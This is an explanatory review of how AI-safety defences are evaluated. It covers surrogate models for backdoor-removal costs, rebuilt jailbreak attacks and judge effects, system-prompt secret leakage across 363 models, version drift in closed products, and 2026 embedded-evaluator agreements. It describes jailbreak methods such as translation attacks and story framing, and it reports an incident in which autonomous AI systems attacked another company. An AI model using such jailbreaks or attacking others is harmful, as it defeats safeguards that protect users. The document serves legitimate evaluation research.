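How the models rank also depends on the attack. An attacker can ask the same question 64 times and combine the most common value for each critical detail. This produced a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 test requests on Qwen3-14B, 6 of 24 on gemma-4-31B and 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B. The defence therefore worked better against this attack on Qwen3-14B than on gemma-4-31B, although it had a larger effect on single answers on gemma-4-31B. The test gave no valid results for three of the eight models, including Qwen3.8-27B.

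Russinovich tested the final recipe against most of the other strong attacks only on Qwen3-14B, one of the models where the defence worked best. One of these attacks, fine-tuning on another model's answers to 100 dangerous requests, reduced the rate of fatal flaws from 83.4% to 29.5%. Models where the defence was weaker before the attack might do worse, but the study does not measure this.

### A model released after the recipe was fixed

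Anyone who designs a defence makes many choices after seeing early results, such as how long to train and which examples to discard. Good results on the models used during development may partly reflect choices that happened to suit those models. Qwen3.8-27B came out after Russinovich had fixed the recipe and the test set, so none of those choices could have been tailored to it.

Its effect was 41.2 points, compared with 37.8 for Qwen3.5-27B, its predecessor of the same size. A forecast based on that predecessor would have been off by 3.4 points, one based on the average of the seven older models (48.7 points) by 7.5, and one based on gemma-4-31B alone by 42.7. The closest relative gave the best of these three forecasts, but one new model is too little evidence for a general rule.

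A new model also comes closer to the defence's intended use. The defence works only if attackers cannot get a copy of the original weights, so a developer has to apply it before first releasing the model. All eight models were already public, so they were stand-ins for an unreleased model.

Russinovich kept the recipe fixed but still had to rebuild the attack and the wrong answers for the new model, retrain, and choose a final version from its results on validation requests. A developer could do all of this before a release, whereas users of photo-cloaking tools cannot redo the cloaking once they have posted a photo. Success on Qwen3.8-27B therefore suggests that the recipe can be repeated, but it is not evidence that a finished defence will keep working as other systems change. A successor from the same developer is also an easier test than a model from an unfamiliar family.

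The new model narrowly met the limit on side effects. Its score for refusing harmless requests rose by 8.5 points, against a limit of 10. The 95% interval extended to 11.2, which is above the limit.

### Estimating the cost of a defence from another model

Evaluators may also use a stand-in to estimate how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) studies this for defences that remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants with poisoned training examples and later activates with a trigger. Benchmarks usually report how much accuracy the poisoned model loses when a defence cleans it, but part of that loss may be damage the defence would do to any model.

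To measure that part, Xu and colleagues train a *never-poisoned twin*. It has the same training recipe and random seed as the poisoned model, with the clean original in place of each poisoned example. (On one benchmark that does not allow zero poisoning, the twin keeps up to ten poisoned images, too few to install a working backdoor.) They then run the same defence on the twin:

cost on the twin = accuracy before the defence − accuracy after it

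A defender who downloads a suspicious model can't build its twin without knowing which examples were poisoned. The *surrogate estimate* puts another clean model in the twin's place, which introduces an error:

error = cost on the twin − cost on the surrogate

A negative error means that the surrogate lost more accuracy than the twin, and so overstated the cost.

Xu and colleagues first calibrated the method on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The surrogates had the same architecture and training recipe as the twins but came from separate training runs. Over eight defence settings and four poisoned models, accuracy after the defence differed between surrogates and twins by an average of −0.02 points (95% interval −0.17 to +0.12). Estimates of the accuracy lost to the defence were off by an average of −0.03 points (−0.48 to +0.42). Retrained copies were therefore accurate on average in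 this experiment, but single estimates were off by up to 0.88 points.

Llama-3.2-3B then served as the surrogate for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family that is more than twice as large. Accuracy is the score on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. The two defences were further fine-tuning, at three learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), and pruning, which removes parts of the network.

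| Defence setting | Points lost by Qwen twin | Points lost by Llama twin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, low rate | 5.22 | 6.60 | −1.38 |
| Fine-tuning, middle rate | 7.20 | 8.80 | −1.60 |
| Fine-tuning, high rate | 9.83 | 12.30 | −2.47 |
| Pruning 20% | 12.40 | 13.00 | −0.60 |
| Pruning 40% | 23.65 | 24.07 | −0.42 |

The loss measured on Llama was larger than the loss on Qwen in all five settings, with a mean error of −1.29 points. The error was about a quarter of Qwen's loss for fine-tuning and 5% or less for pruning. The order of the five settings by size of loss was the same on both models.

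The evidence is too limited to justify subtracting 1.29 points from future estimates. The five settings are versions of only two defences, and the Llama results come from a single poisoned model and its twin. Xu and colleagues treat the language-model work as exploratory, with defence settings too demanding for practical use.

Separate training runs of Qwen2.5-7B also differed by similar amounts. In a related test, four clean Qwen models used as surrogates for a Qwen twin gave errors from −0.5 to +3.0 points, so an error the size of Llama's can arise without a change of model family. Mistral-7B would have been a far worse choice than Llama, because under the same defence a clean Mistral lost 26.0 points and a clean Qwen lost 7.7. A trial on clean models can reveal a mismatch this large, but it cannot guarantee that a surrogate is accurate.

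All these errors are differences in test scores, so they measure usefulness and not robustness. Nobody can use the −1.29 to estimate the target gap, because it is not a difference in attack success. Two models could lose the same accuracy to a defence while only one kept its backdoor. In the image experiments, the same fine-tuning settings left the backdoor working 1.5% of the time in a public benchmark's set-up and 36.9% of the time in the team's own. The two set-ups differed in network, share of poisoned data and code.

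### Size, family and training history

Two base models usually differ in size, family and training history. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B differ in all three, so their results cannot show which difference caused the error. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, outsiders do not know all the differences.

The three Qwen3.5 models in *Fool's Gold* come closest to a test of whether model size matters. The effect rose from 6.6 points at 9 billion parameters to 37.8 at 27 billion and 58.5 at 122 billion. But Russinovich says this is "not a scale law", because the final versions had different amounts of defence training and faced different attacks. The 9-billion version had completed only the first stage of training. Size was a poor guide to results in other comparisons too. Qwen3-14B had a larger effect than the two bigger Qwen3.5 models, and in the work by Xu and colleagues, Mistral-7B lost far more accuracy than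 Llama even though it was closer in size to Qwen2.5-7B.

Model family seems to matter more than size, since gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B are similar in size but their effects differ by 46 points. But families can differ in architecture, original training data and safety training, and the study can't separate these factors.

*MetaDefense* includes one comparison that mostly isolates the effect of further training. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat have the same size and architecture, but the chat version had further training to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. With the defence in place, the role-play attack succeeded 6.4% of the time on the plain model and 0.3% on the chat version. Some of the difference may come from the prompt format, which Jiang and Pan adapted for chat models.

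The clearest evidence on training history comes from image classifiers. Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, keeping the network and data the same. When the rate never fell during the original training, three defences appeared to improve a matching model that had never been poisoned by an average of 1.84 points. When the rate fell gradually, as is usual, the same defences worsened it by 0.78 points. The apparent improvement arose because the defences' own fine-tuning made up for training that the original run had left out. On models built for another backdoor attack, switching from a falling rate to one that never fell turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

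The schedule also affected robustness. On that second attack, the three defences reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5% or less in all 33 runs with the falling-rate schedule, but in only 15 of 33 without it. None of the three studies made such a controlled change to a language model's original training.

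## Rebuilding a published defence or attack

A defence or attack rebuilt from its published description may differ from the original in ways that nobody notices. A weak copy of a defence makes the original look easier to break than it is, while a weak copy of an attack makes the defences it is tested against look stronger than they are.

### Weak copies and who they favour

DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences on image classifiers, contained both kinds of error. Its makers had rebuilt many published methods to fit one system. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found at least one significant flaw in each. On handwritten digits, DEEPSEC's version of the one-step attack FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time, compared with 66% for Carlini's version on the same model.

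DEEPSEC rebuilt adversarial training with PGD, the repeated version of FGSM. The original method trains a large network on altered images only, for 83 passes through the data. DEEPSEC used a small network, mixed in unaltered images and stopped after 20 passes. It reported that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better than PGD training, which contradicted earlier results.

A weak copy of a defence raises R(D′,S) above R(D,S), so the copy gap is negative and the original defence looks worse than it is. A weak copy of an attack lowers the measured rate r, which widens the attack gap and makes the defence look better than it is. If both copies are weak, the errors partly cancel.

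A weak copy also tends to favour whoever made it. Researchers rebuild a defence to show that their new attack beats it, or an attack to show that their new defence withstands it. A bug that weakens the copy gives them the result they hoped for, so even an honest researcher has little reason to look for it.

### A different judge or number of tries

A rebuilt attack can work exactly like the original and still get a different score if the rebuilder judges success differently. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three open models with three judges. One method translates the request into a language such as Zulu and translates the reply back into English. A keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave this method a 96.0% success rate. A language model that rated how specific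 and convincing the replies were gave it 2.7%. The team read 50 of the replies from one model, and 31 just repeated the request in English.

No fixed correction would convert one judge's scores into another's. A classifier trained on human preferences gave the translation method 62.7%, far above the language model's score. But it gave 0% to DeepInception, a method that hides the request in a story, while the language model gave that method 37.3%.

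The number of tries can matter as much as the judge. On one model, a method that rewords the request beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewording method from five separate searches to one and gave DeepInception five replies instead of one, DeepInception won by 50 points. Someone rebuilding these methods who guessed the settings from an unclear paper could easily rank them in the wrong order.

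### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the three attempts to measure the accuracy of copies. One AI agent reads a jailbreak paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan line by line. The team rebuilt 30 attacks this way, in an average of 28 minutes each, and ran each one on the model and test set from its paper, with the same judge where practical. The agents could read the original code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper for the other eight.

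On average, the copies' success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Individual copies were much less accurate. The differences ranged from −16.0 to +20.0 points, and six exceeded 10 points:

| Attack | Published success rate | Copy's success rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
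| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

A mean near zero can hide errors like these because positive and negative differences cancel. If dᵢ is the difference for attack i, then

mean difference = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

mean absolute difference = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n

The differences for three attacks, SATA-MLM (+20.0), ISA (−16.0) and Past-Tense (−4.1), nearly cancel, so their mean is −0.03 points even though their mean absolute difference is 13.4. For all 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues report a mean absolute difference of 5.7 points. Three of their printed differences don't match the success rates beside them. Recalculating from those rates gives a mean absolute difference of 5.9 and leaves the mean difference at +0.26.

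The overall mean also combines two groups with opposite average errors. The eight copies made from the paper alone averaged 4.5 points below the published rates, and the 22 made with the original code averaged 2.0 points above them. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since seven of the eight attacks without code had published rates above 86%, which left their copies little room to score higher.

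The mean is also so close to zero because the team corrected errors in only one direction. When a copy fell more than 10 points short, a more thorough agent tried to repair it, and the team kept the new version only if it did at least as well. The team did not review copies that did too well in this way. The agent tried to repair six attacks. Without these repairs, the overall mean would have been roughly −1.5 to −2 points.

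Someone testing a defence wants the strongest attack the threat model allows, so a copy that beats the original isn't necessarily a problem. SATA-MLM's copy gained partly from stronger retries, which would matter if the threat model limited the number of tries. The 88% is also a result for an improved attack and should not be credited to the published one.

Papers leave out many of the details a rebuilder needs. In a separate test on five attacks, copies made from the paper alone succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, and copies made with the code succeeded 86.3% of the time. The published average was 77.0%. For GTA, the most complicated of the five, access to the code added 48.6 percentage points. The result also depends on the rebuilder. With the same paper and code, the GTA copy's success rate fell from 100% to 46% when a different AI model wrote the plan.

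Even a close copy of the code may not reproduce the published rate. Fang and colleagues compared four copies with the original code by hand, and all four passed. One was ReNeLLM, whose prompts were nearly word for word the same, yet its success rate was 13.5 points above the published rate. For ISA, the team suspects that details such as message formatting and the limit on reply length caused the difference, because the main logic matched.

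### Running the original code

When the original code or model is available, running it avoids most of these problems. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that modify a model's weights or internal activity. For five defended versions of Llama 3, they attacked the weights that the defences' designers had released, so there was no gap between copy and original. They also tried 40 settings for each attack on each model, which reduces the risk that a badly tuned attack makes a defence look strong. Their toolkit includes rebuilt versions of seven defences. Two of these are among the five they attacked in original form, so anyone could attack both versions and measure the difference.

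Original code is often missing or broken. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 35 published techniques for making models more robust, private, fair or traceable. They dropped 11 for which they could find no public code, four designed for tables of data instead of images, and six whose code had bugs they could not fix, which left 14 (40%).

The Landseer team counts a technique as reproduced if its result falls within 3% of the published one, and says all 14 met this standard. But the team's own table marks two of the techniques it used as not reproduced. One is a 2019 form of adversarial training that depends on outdated graphics software, and the other is a 2016 method for private training that worked only with a different network. The team got consistent results for these two after changing the set-up, which is a looser standard. The table marks most of the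 other techniques the team used as reproduced, including MagNet, which cleans up altered images, and Co-teaching, which handles wrongly labelled training data.

The paper does not give the reproduced values, so readers can't check how close these matches were. It also doesn't specify whether 3% means three percentage points or 3% of the published value. For a published attack success rate of 2%, the first reading allows anything up to 5%, while the second allows only 1.94% to 2.06%. If the standard means percentage points, 13 of the 30 copies in *Jailbreak Foundry* would meet it.

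### Two defences with no public code

Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, had no original code to run. Their attack targets 3D scenes made of many small coloured blobs, a format called Gaussian splatting. It changes the blobs so that an object looks different from certain angles, and software that should detect a car, for example, misses it. They wanted to test the attack against two defences, DefenseSplat and DEGauss, and rebuilt both from their papers. Before attacking the copies, they compared them with the published results. These are the closest and worst matches for each defence:

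| Defence | Measure | Original paper | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefenseSplat | Reduction in blobs, first collection of scenes | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DefenseSplat | Reduction in blobs, second collection | 62.1% | 83.3% |
| DEGauss | Image quality kept, Bicycle scene (higher is better) | 32.84 | 32.83 |
| DEGauss | Success of unwanted edits, Face scene (lower is better) | 0.0325 | 0.1244 |

The exact match on DefenseSplat may be partly luck, because the original figure covers a whole collection and the copy's figure comes from one scene. The 83.3% also comes from a single scene.

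DEGauss is meant to spoil unwanted edits, and the copy did this worse than the original in six of nine comparisons. It preserved image quality almost exactly as well as the original, but a defence that did nothing would preserve it perfectly. Hull and colleagues say their copy is "no stronger than the original" and wrongly conclude that a weakened defence cannot explain their attack's success. If the copy is weaker, that may be why the attack succeeded. Their copy restored only 2.5% of the detections lost to the attack, and the original might have restored more.

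The DefenseSplat copy removed more blobs than the original, so it does not seem too weak on that measure. It restored 6.1% of the lost detections. But a filter that removes too much could make objects harder to recognise. When a car was disguised as grass, detectors found it in 24.8% of views before filtering and 13.2% after.

Publishing the comparison was still good practice because it lets readers see the weakness in the argument. Most papers that attack a rebuilt defence would be easier to judge if they included a table like this.

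### The order of checks

The strongest available check starts by reproducing the original result under the original conditions, with the same model, data, judge and number of tries. The researchers who tested attacks on traffic sign recognition did this before trying their copies on real cars. Several runs are better than one, because results vary by chance. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so a single run could easily differ from the published figure by that much.

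The rebuilder then changes one component at a time until the set-up is the one they want to study. Suppose a paper reports 40% for an attack and the copy gets 46% under the original conditions. With a stricter judge the rate falls to 30%, and on a new model, with the stricter judge, it rises to 55%. All these figures are invented. The total change is

55 − 40 = (46 − 40) + (30 − 46) + (55 − 30) = 6 − 16 + 25 = 15 points

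With the same judge, the difference between the models is 25 points, although a reader who saw only the 40% and the 55% might think the new model was 15 points easier to attack. No deliberate change explains the remaining 6 points. The rebuilder should report this unexplained difference, with its sign, for each attack or defence instead of averaging it over many.

The judge is the easiest component to isolate, because two judges can score the same saved replies. Other components can be harder to separate. Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of searches and the number of replies together, so they could not say how much each contributed to the reversed ranking. The order of the changes can also matter, since a judge may be lenient with one model's replies and strict with another's. Changing the base model adds the differences between models to any error in the copy, so that change should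 come after the copy has passed the first check.

A match with the published result also shows only that the copy performs like the original against the attack used in that test. The two defences might both stop a weak attack every time but differ greatly against a stronger one. If the original paper used only weak attacks, the copy could match every published number and still have a large copy gap.

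### When the original is proprietary

Outsiders usually cannot carry out even the first check for a proprietary defence. The company may not have published a result, or its result may depend on a private model and private test questions. McKenzie's team, for example, could not put its open classifiers in front of Claude and repeat Anthropic's contest under the same conditions.

A copy adjusted to match a company's published success rate can still behave differently from the deployed system. A weak classifier that blocks nearly everything suspicious and a strong one that blocks much less could let through the same share of attacks in one test but might respond very differently to the next attack. Matching the rate of refused benign requests as well would rule out some bad copies, but many designs could still fit both numbers.

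A rebuilder can make several plausible versions and report the range of results. A wide range would show that the undisclosed details strongly affect the results. A narrow range would be more encouraging, but the original's result could still fall outside it, because every version might share the same wrong guess. Without access to the original, the rebuilder can't determine the size or sign of the copy gap.

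## Testing the deployed system directly

Attacking the deployed system directly avoids the copy gap and the target gap, but not the attack gap. The company may also change the system at any time, and an outsider who sees only its answers often can't tell which part of the system produced them.

### Which version answered

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks against language models is not making progress. One of their reasons is that companies silently update many influential closed models and patch them as new attacks come out. Evaluators may not know which version they tested. If someone repeats the test a month later and gets a different result, the cause could be an error in either test or a change to the product.

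Let D₁ and M₁ be the defence and model on the day of the test, D₂ and M₂ the ones people use today, and r the measured attack success rate. Then

R(D₂,M₂) − r = [R(D₂,M₂) − R(D₁,M₁)] + [R(D₁,M₁) − r]

The bracket R(D₁,M₁) − r is the attack gap on the day of the test. The other bracket is the effect of everything the company has changed since then, and it can be positive or negative. Last month's product is in effect a stand-in for today's, so r is a lower bound only for the version the evaluator attacked.

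Such changes can be large. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether chatbots can recognise prime numbers. The results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between March 2023 and that June, when newer versions were tested. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

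Testing through a gateway adds more uncertainty. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested 363 models through OpenRouter, a gateway that offers models from many providers through one interface. They gave each model a secret code to protect, and an AI agent steered by a researcher got 296 of them to reveal it. The team fixed its list of model names before starting, but a gateway may route the same name to different versions, so the tester depends on the gateway as well as the developer to keep the model unchanged. Each leak was a real failure of the version tested, but the model now served under that name might not leak.

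Evaluators can limit how much an update to the system distorts a comparison. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether adding a warning to each prompt protects a chatbot, and finds that attacks succeed 40% of the time without the warning on Monday and 25% with it on Thursday. If the company installed a filter on Wednesday that cut every success rate by 15 points, the warning had no effect. Sending requests with and without the warning in random order over the same days would avoid this mistake, because an update would affect both groups about equally. Another update the following week could still make both success rates out of date.

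### What refused, and what the company fixed

A refusal can come from the model's training or from a filter on its input or output. Products may also contain a hidden system prompt (instructions the company places before the user's message), web search and settings that adapt to the user. Some products show which part blocked a request, as Claude Opus 4 did when McKenzie's team attacked it.

Knowing what produced a refusal helps predict how the same model will respond in other products. If a filter produced it, the model may be much easier to attack in a product without that filter.

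As Schwinn and colleagues noted, it's also hard to tell why a published attack has stopped working. The company may have fixed the weakness or only blocked that attack. If an evaluator tries close variants and they still succeed, the company has probably blocked only the published wording. If 50 variants all fail, the fix is probably broader, but a true success rate of 6% would still produce 50 failures in a row about one time in twenty. The result would also be little evidence about a different kind of attack, or about whether the improvement came from the model or a filter.

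The judge that scores the replies can introduce another hidden error. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence can get a near-perfect score if its output filter resembles the evaluator's judge, because the filter removes the replies the judge would have counted as harmful and both miss the same others. Evaluators who build their own defence can check for this, but those testing a commercial product can't see its filter, so they need people to read some of the replies the judge marked as harmless.

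### The argument for using open models

Michaelov and colleagues conclude from problems like these that closed models are generally unsuitable for research on how language models behave. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that a test is meant to show something about how a model will behave in future, so the model must stay the same under the same name. Closed products often change, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users specify an exact version, commits to keeping it available and gives assurances that both promises hold. A downloaded model stays fixed, provided the researcher keeps a copy in case the developer replaces or withdraws the files.

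The next premise is that a claim about a language model needs evidence about the model itself, apart from the filters and other software around it. Outsiders can't separate the two in a closed product, but they can run an open-weight model on its own.

Michaelov and colleagues add that many research questions can't be answered from a model's text output alone. For example, researchers usually measure a model's confidence in a medical diagnosis by the probability it assigns to its answer. Asking the model to state its confidence is an unreliable substitute, because the figure it gives may not match that probability. Text output also lacks the gradients that white-box attacks use in robustness tests.

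If this is right, researchers can't reliably use closed models to measure what a language model does, compare it with another or explain its behaviour, unless they find a way around these problems. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use an open-weight model wherever possible, and tell reviewers that they can validly reject a paper for drawing an unjustified inference from a closed one. They make an exception for existence proofs, because one harmful answer from a product shows that the product can give harmful answers, whichever version gave it.

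The strongest objection to testing an open model instead of the product is that the results may be sound for the open model but weak evidence about the product people use. For instance, anyone can rerun the attacks on the open safeguard pipeline, which makes the result more reliable, but the 71% success rate is not an estimate for Claude.

Michaelov and colleagues partly agree. They say that researchers who study the effects of AI on people should generally use deployed systems. They also concede that, if the version problem were solved, researchers could evaluate and compare closed products as wholes, but could not explain why one did better than another.

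That concession covers much of what a chatbot's users want to know. They care little whether the model or a filter stops an attack, as long as something does. For that, they need a test that uses a strong attack on a known version. The premises about separating components and seeing inside the model matter far more to someone who wants to know why a defence worked, or whether it would work on another system. So the argument makes a convincing case that a closed test can explain little, but it does not show that an open test reveals more about a particular product.

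### Access before 2026, and access from a distance

An evaluator given internal access by the company could avoid most of these problems, as the Gmail study showed when Google's own engineers took part. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes some earlier access for outsiders. Cybersecurity and biosafety testers received models with and without safety mitigations, and several organisations could read the models' reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer.

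OpenAI provided the less protected models so that testers could measure underlying capabilities. An evaluator could also use them to estimate how much the safeguards help, by running the same attacks on a less protected model and its safeguarded counterpart and subtracting one success rate from the other. The difference would reflect the combined effect of all the safeguards. It could also include the effects of different training, because OpenAI makes its "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests, by training them further and not just by turning off a filter.

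The contracts gave OpenAI a good deal of control over what the public learned. Testers needed the company's written approval to publish, and anything they produced with an unreleased model counted as confidential.

Testers can do this kind of work remotely. In a secure remote evaluation, the company would keep the weights on its own machines, run the evaluator's code there and return only the results both sides had agreed on. The evaluator could then run a white-box attack without holding the weights. Similarly, the US National Deep Inference Fabric already lets researchers study the internal states of widely used open-weight models that run on its computers.

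For a closed product, the evaluator would also need assurance that the company had tested the version customers use, with its filters attached. Secure hardware can sign a record of the exact files it ran, which would confirm the version if the company also proved that its public service used the same files. The company would have to limit the results it returned, because enough detailed outputs or gradients could help someone copy the model. A remote evaluator could measure a defence's effect only if the company provided a way to run the system without it.

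### The 2026 arrangements

Most outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends placing evaluators inside AI companies continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It adds that evaluators inside a company can have deeper access under stronger security controls.

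On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require that certain sensitive findings be redacted.

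A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. In the table below, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training.

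| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions; METR can disclose that it did so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
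| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

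### Whether evaluators can test a defence

None of this guarantees that testers can compare a model with and without a defence, which would measure the defence's effect. Transluce may run some of its own tests on the models it receives, but its published terms don't give it the right to switch off or modify a safeguard, or to compare the model with an undefended version. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

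To help test a defence that changes the model's weights, an evaluator could run the same attacks on checkpoints from before and after the safety training. But if the model also learned other things in between, the difference in results would not measure the effect of the safety training alone. Checkpoints do not help with filters, which sit outside the model.

The closest thing to a test of a defence is METR's work on OpenAI's monitors, which watch for misbehaviour by the company's own models. OpenAI reports that METR recently took part in a stress test of its monitoring and that they have preliminarily agreed to another. The opponent in such a test is the model rather than an outside customer using a jailbreak. OpenAI's initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so even a complete report might contain little about how well ChatGPT's filters resist attack.

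### Results that others cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives an early idea of what readers can expect, although it assesses how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than how well a defence works. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

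METR was allowed to say all this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. They still can't check the reasoning, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Similarly, readers couldn't judge the attack gap if a redacted defence test gave a success rate but left out the attack method, the number of tries or the rules for scoring replies.

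Delaying publication can also mean that the published result describes a version the company has already repaired. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* likewise provides for telling developers about the most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks, before the public. This protects users, but readers won't know whether the repair worked unless the evaluator tests again.

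Companies also influence who evaluates them and what the evaluators see. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

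Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it has agreed to report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can check whether the public version is a fair summary, but it can't rerun the tests for the public.

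EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's scheme that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Outside researchers can't repeat a test on a checkpoint they can't obtain, but another embedded team could. OpenAI has given its four assessors different questions. If two of them tested the same safeguard separately and published both success rates, readers would at least learn how much the result depends on who runs the attack.
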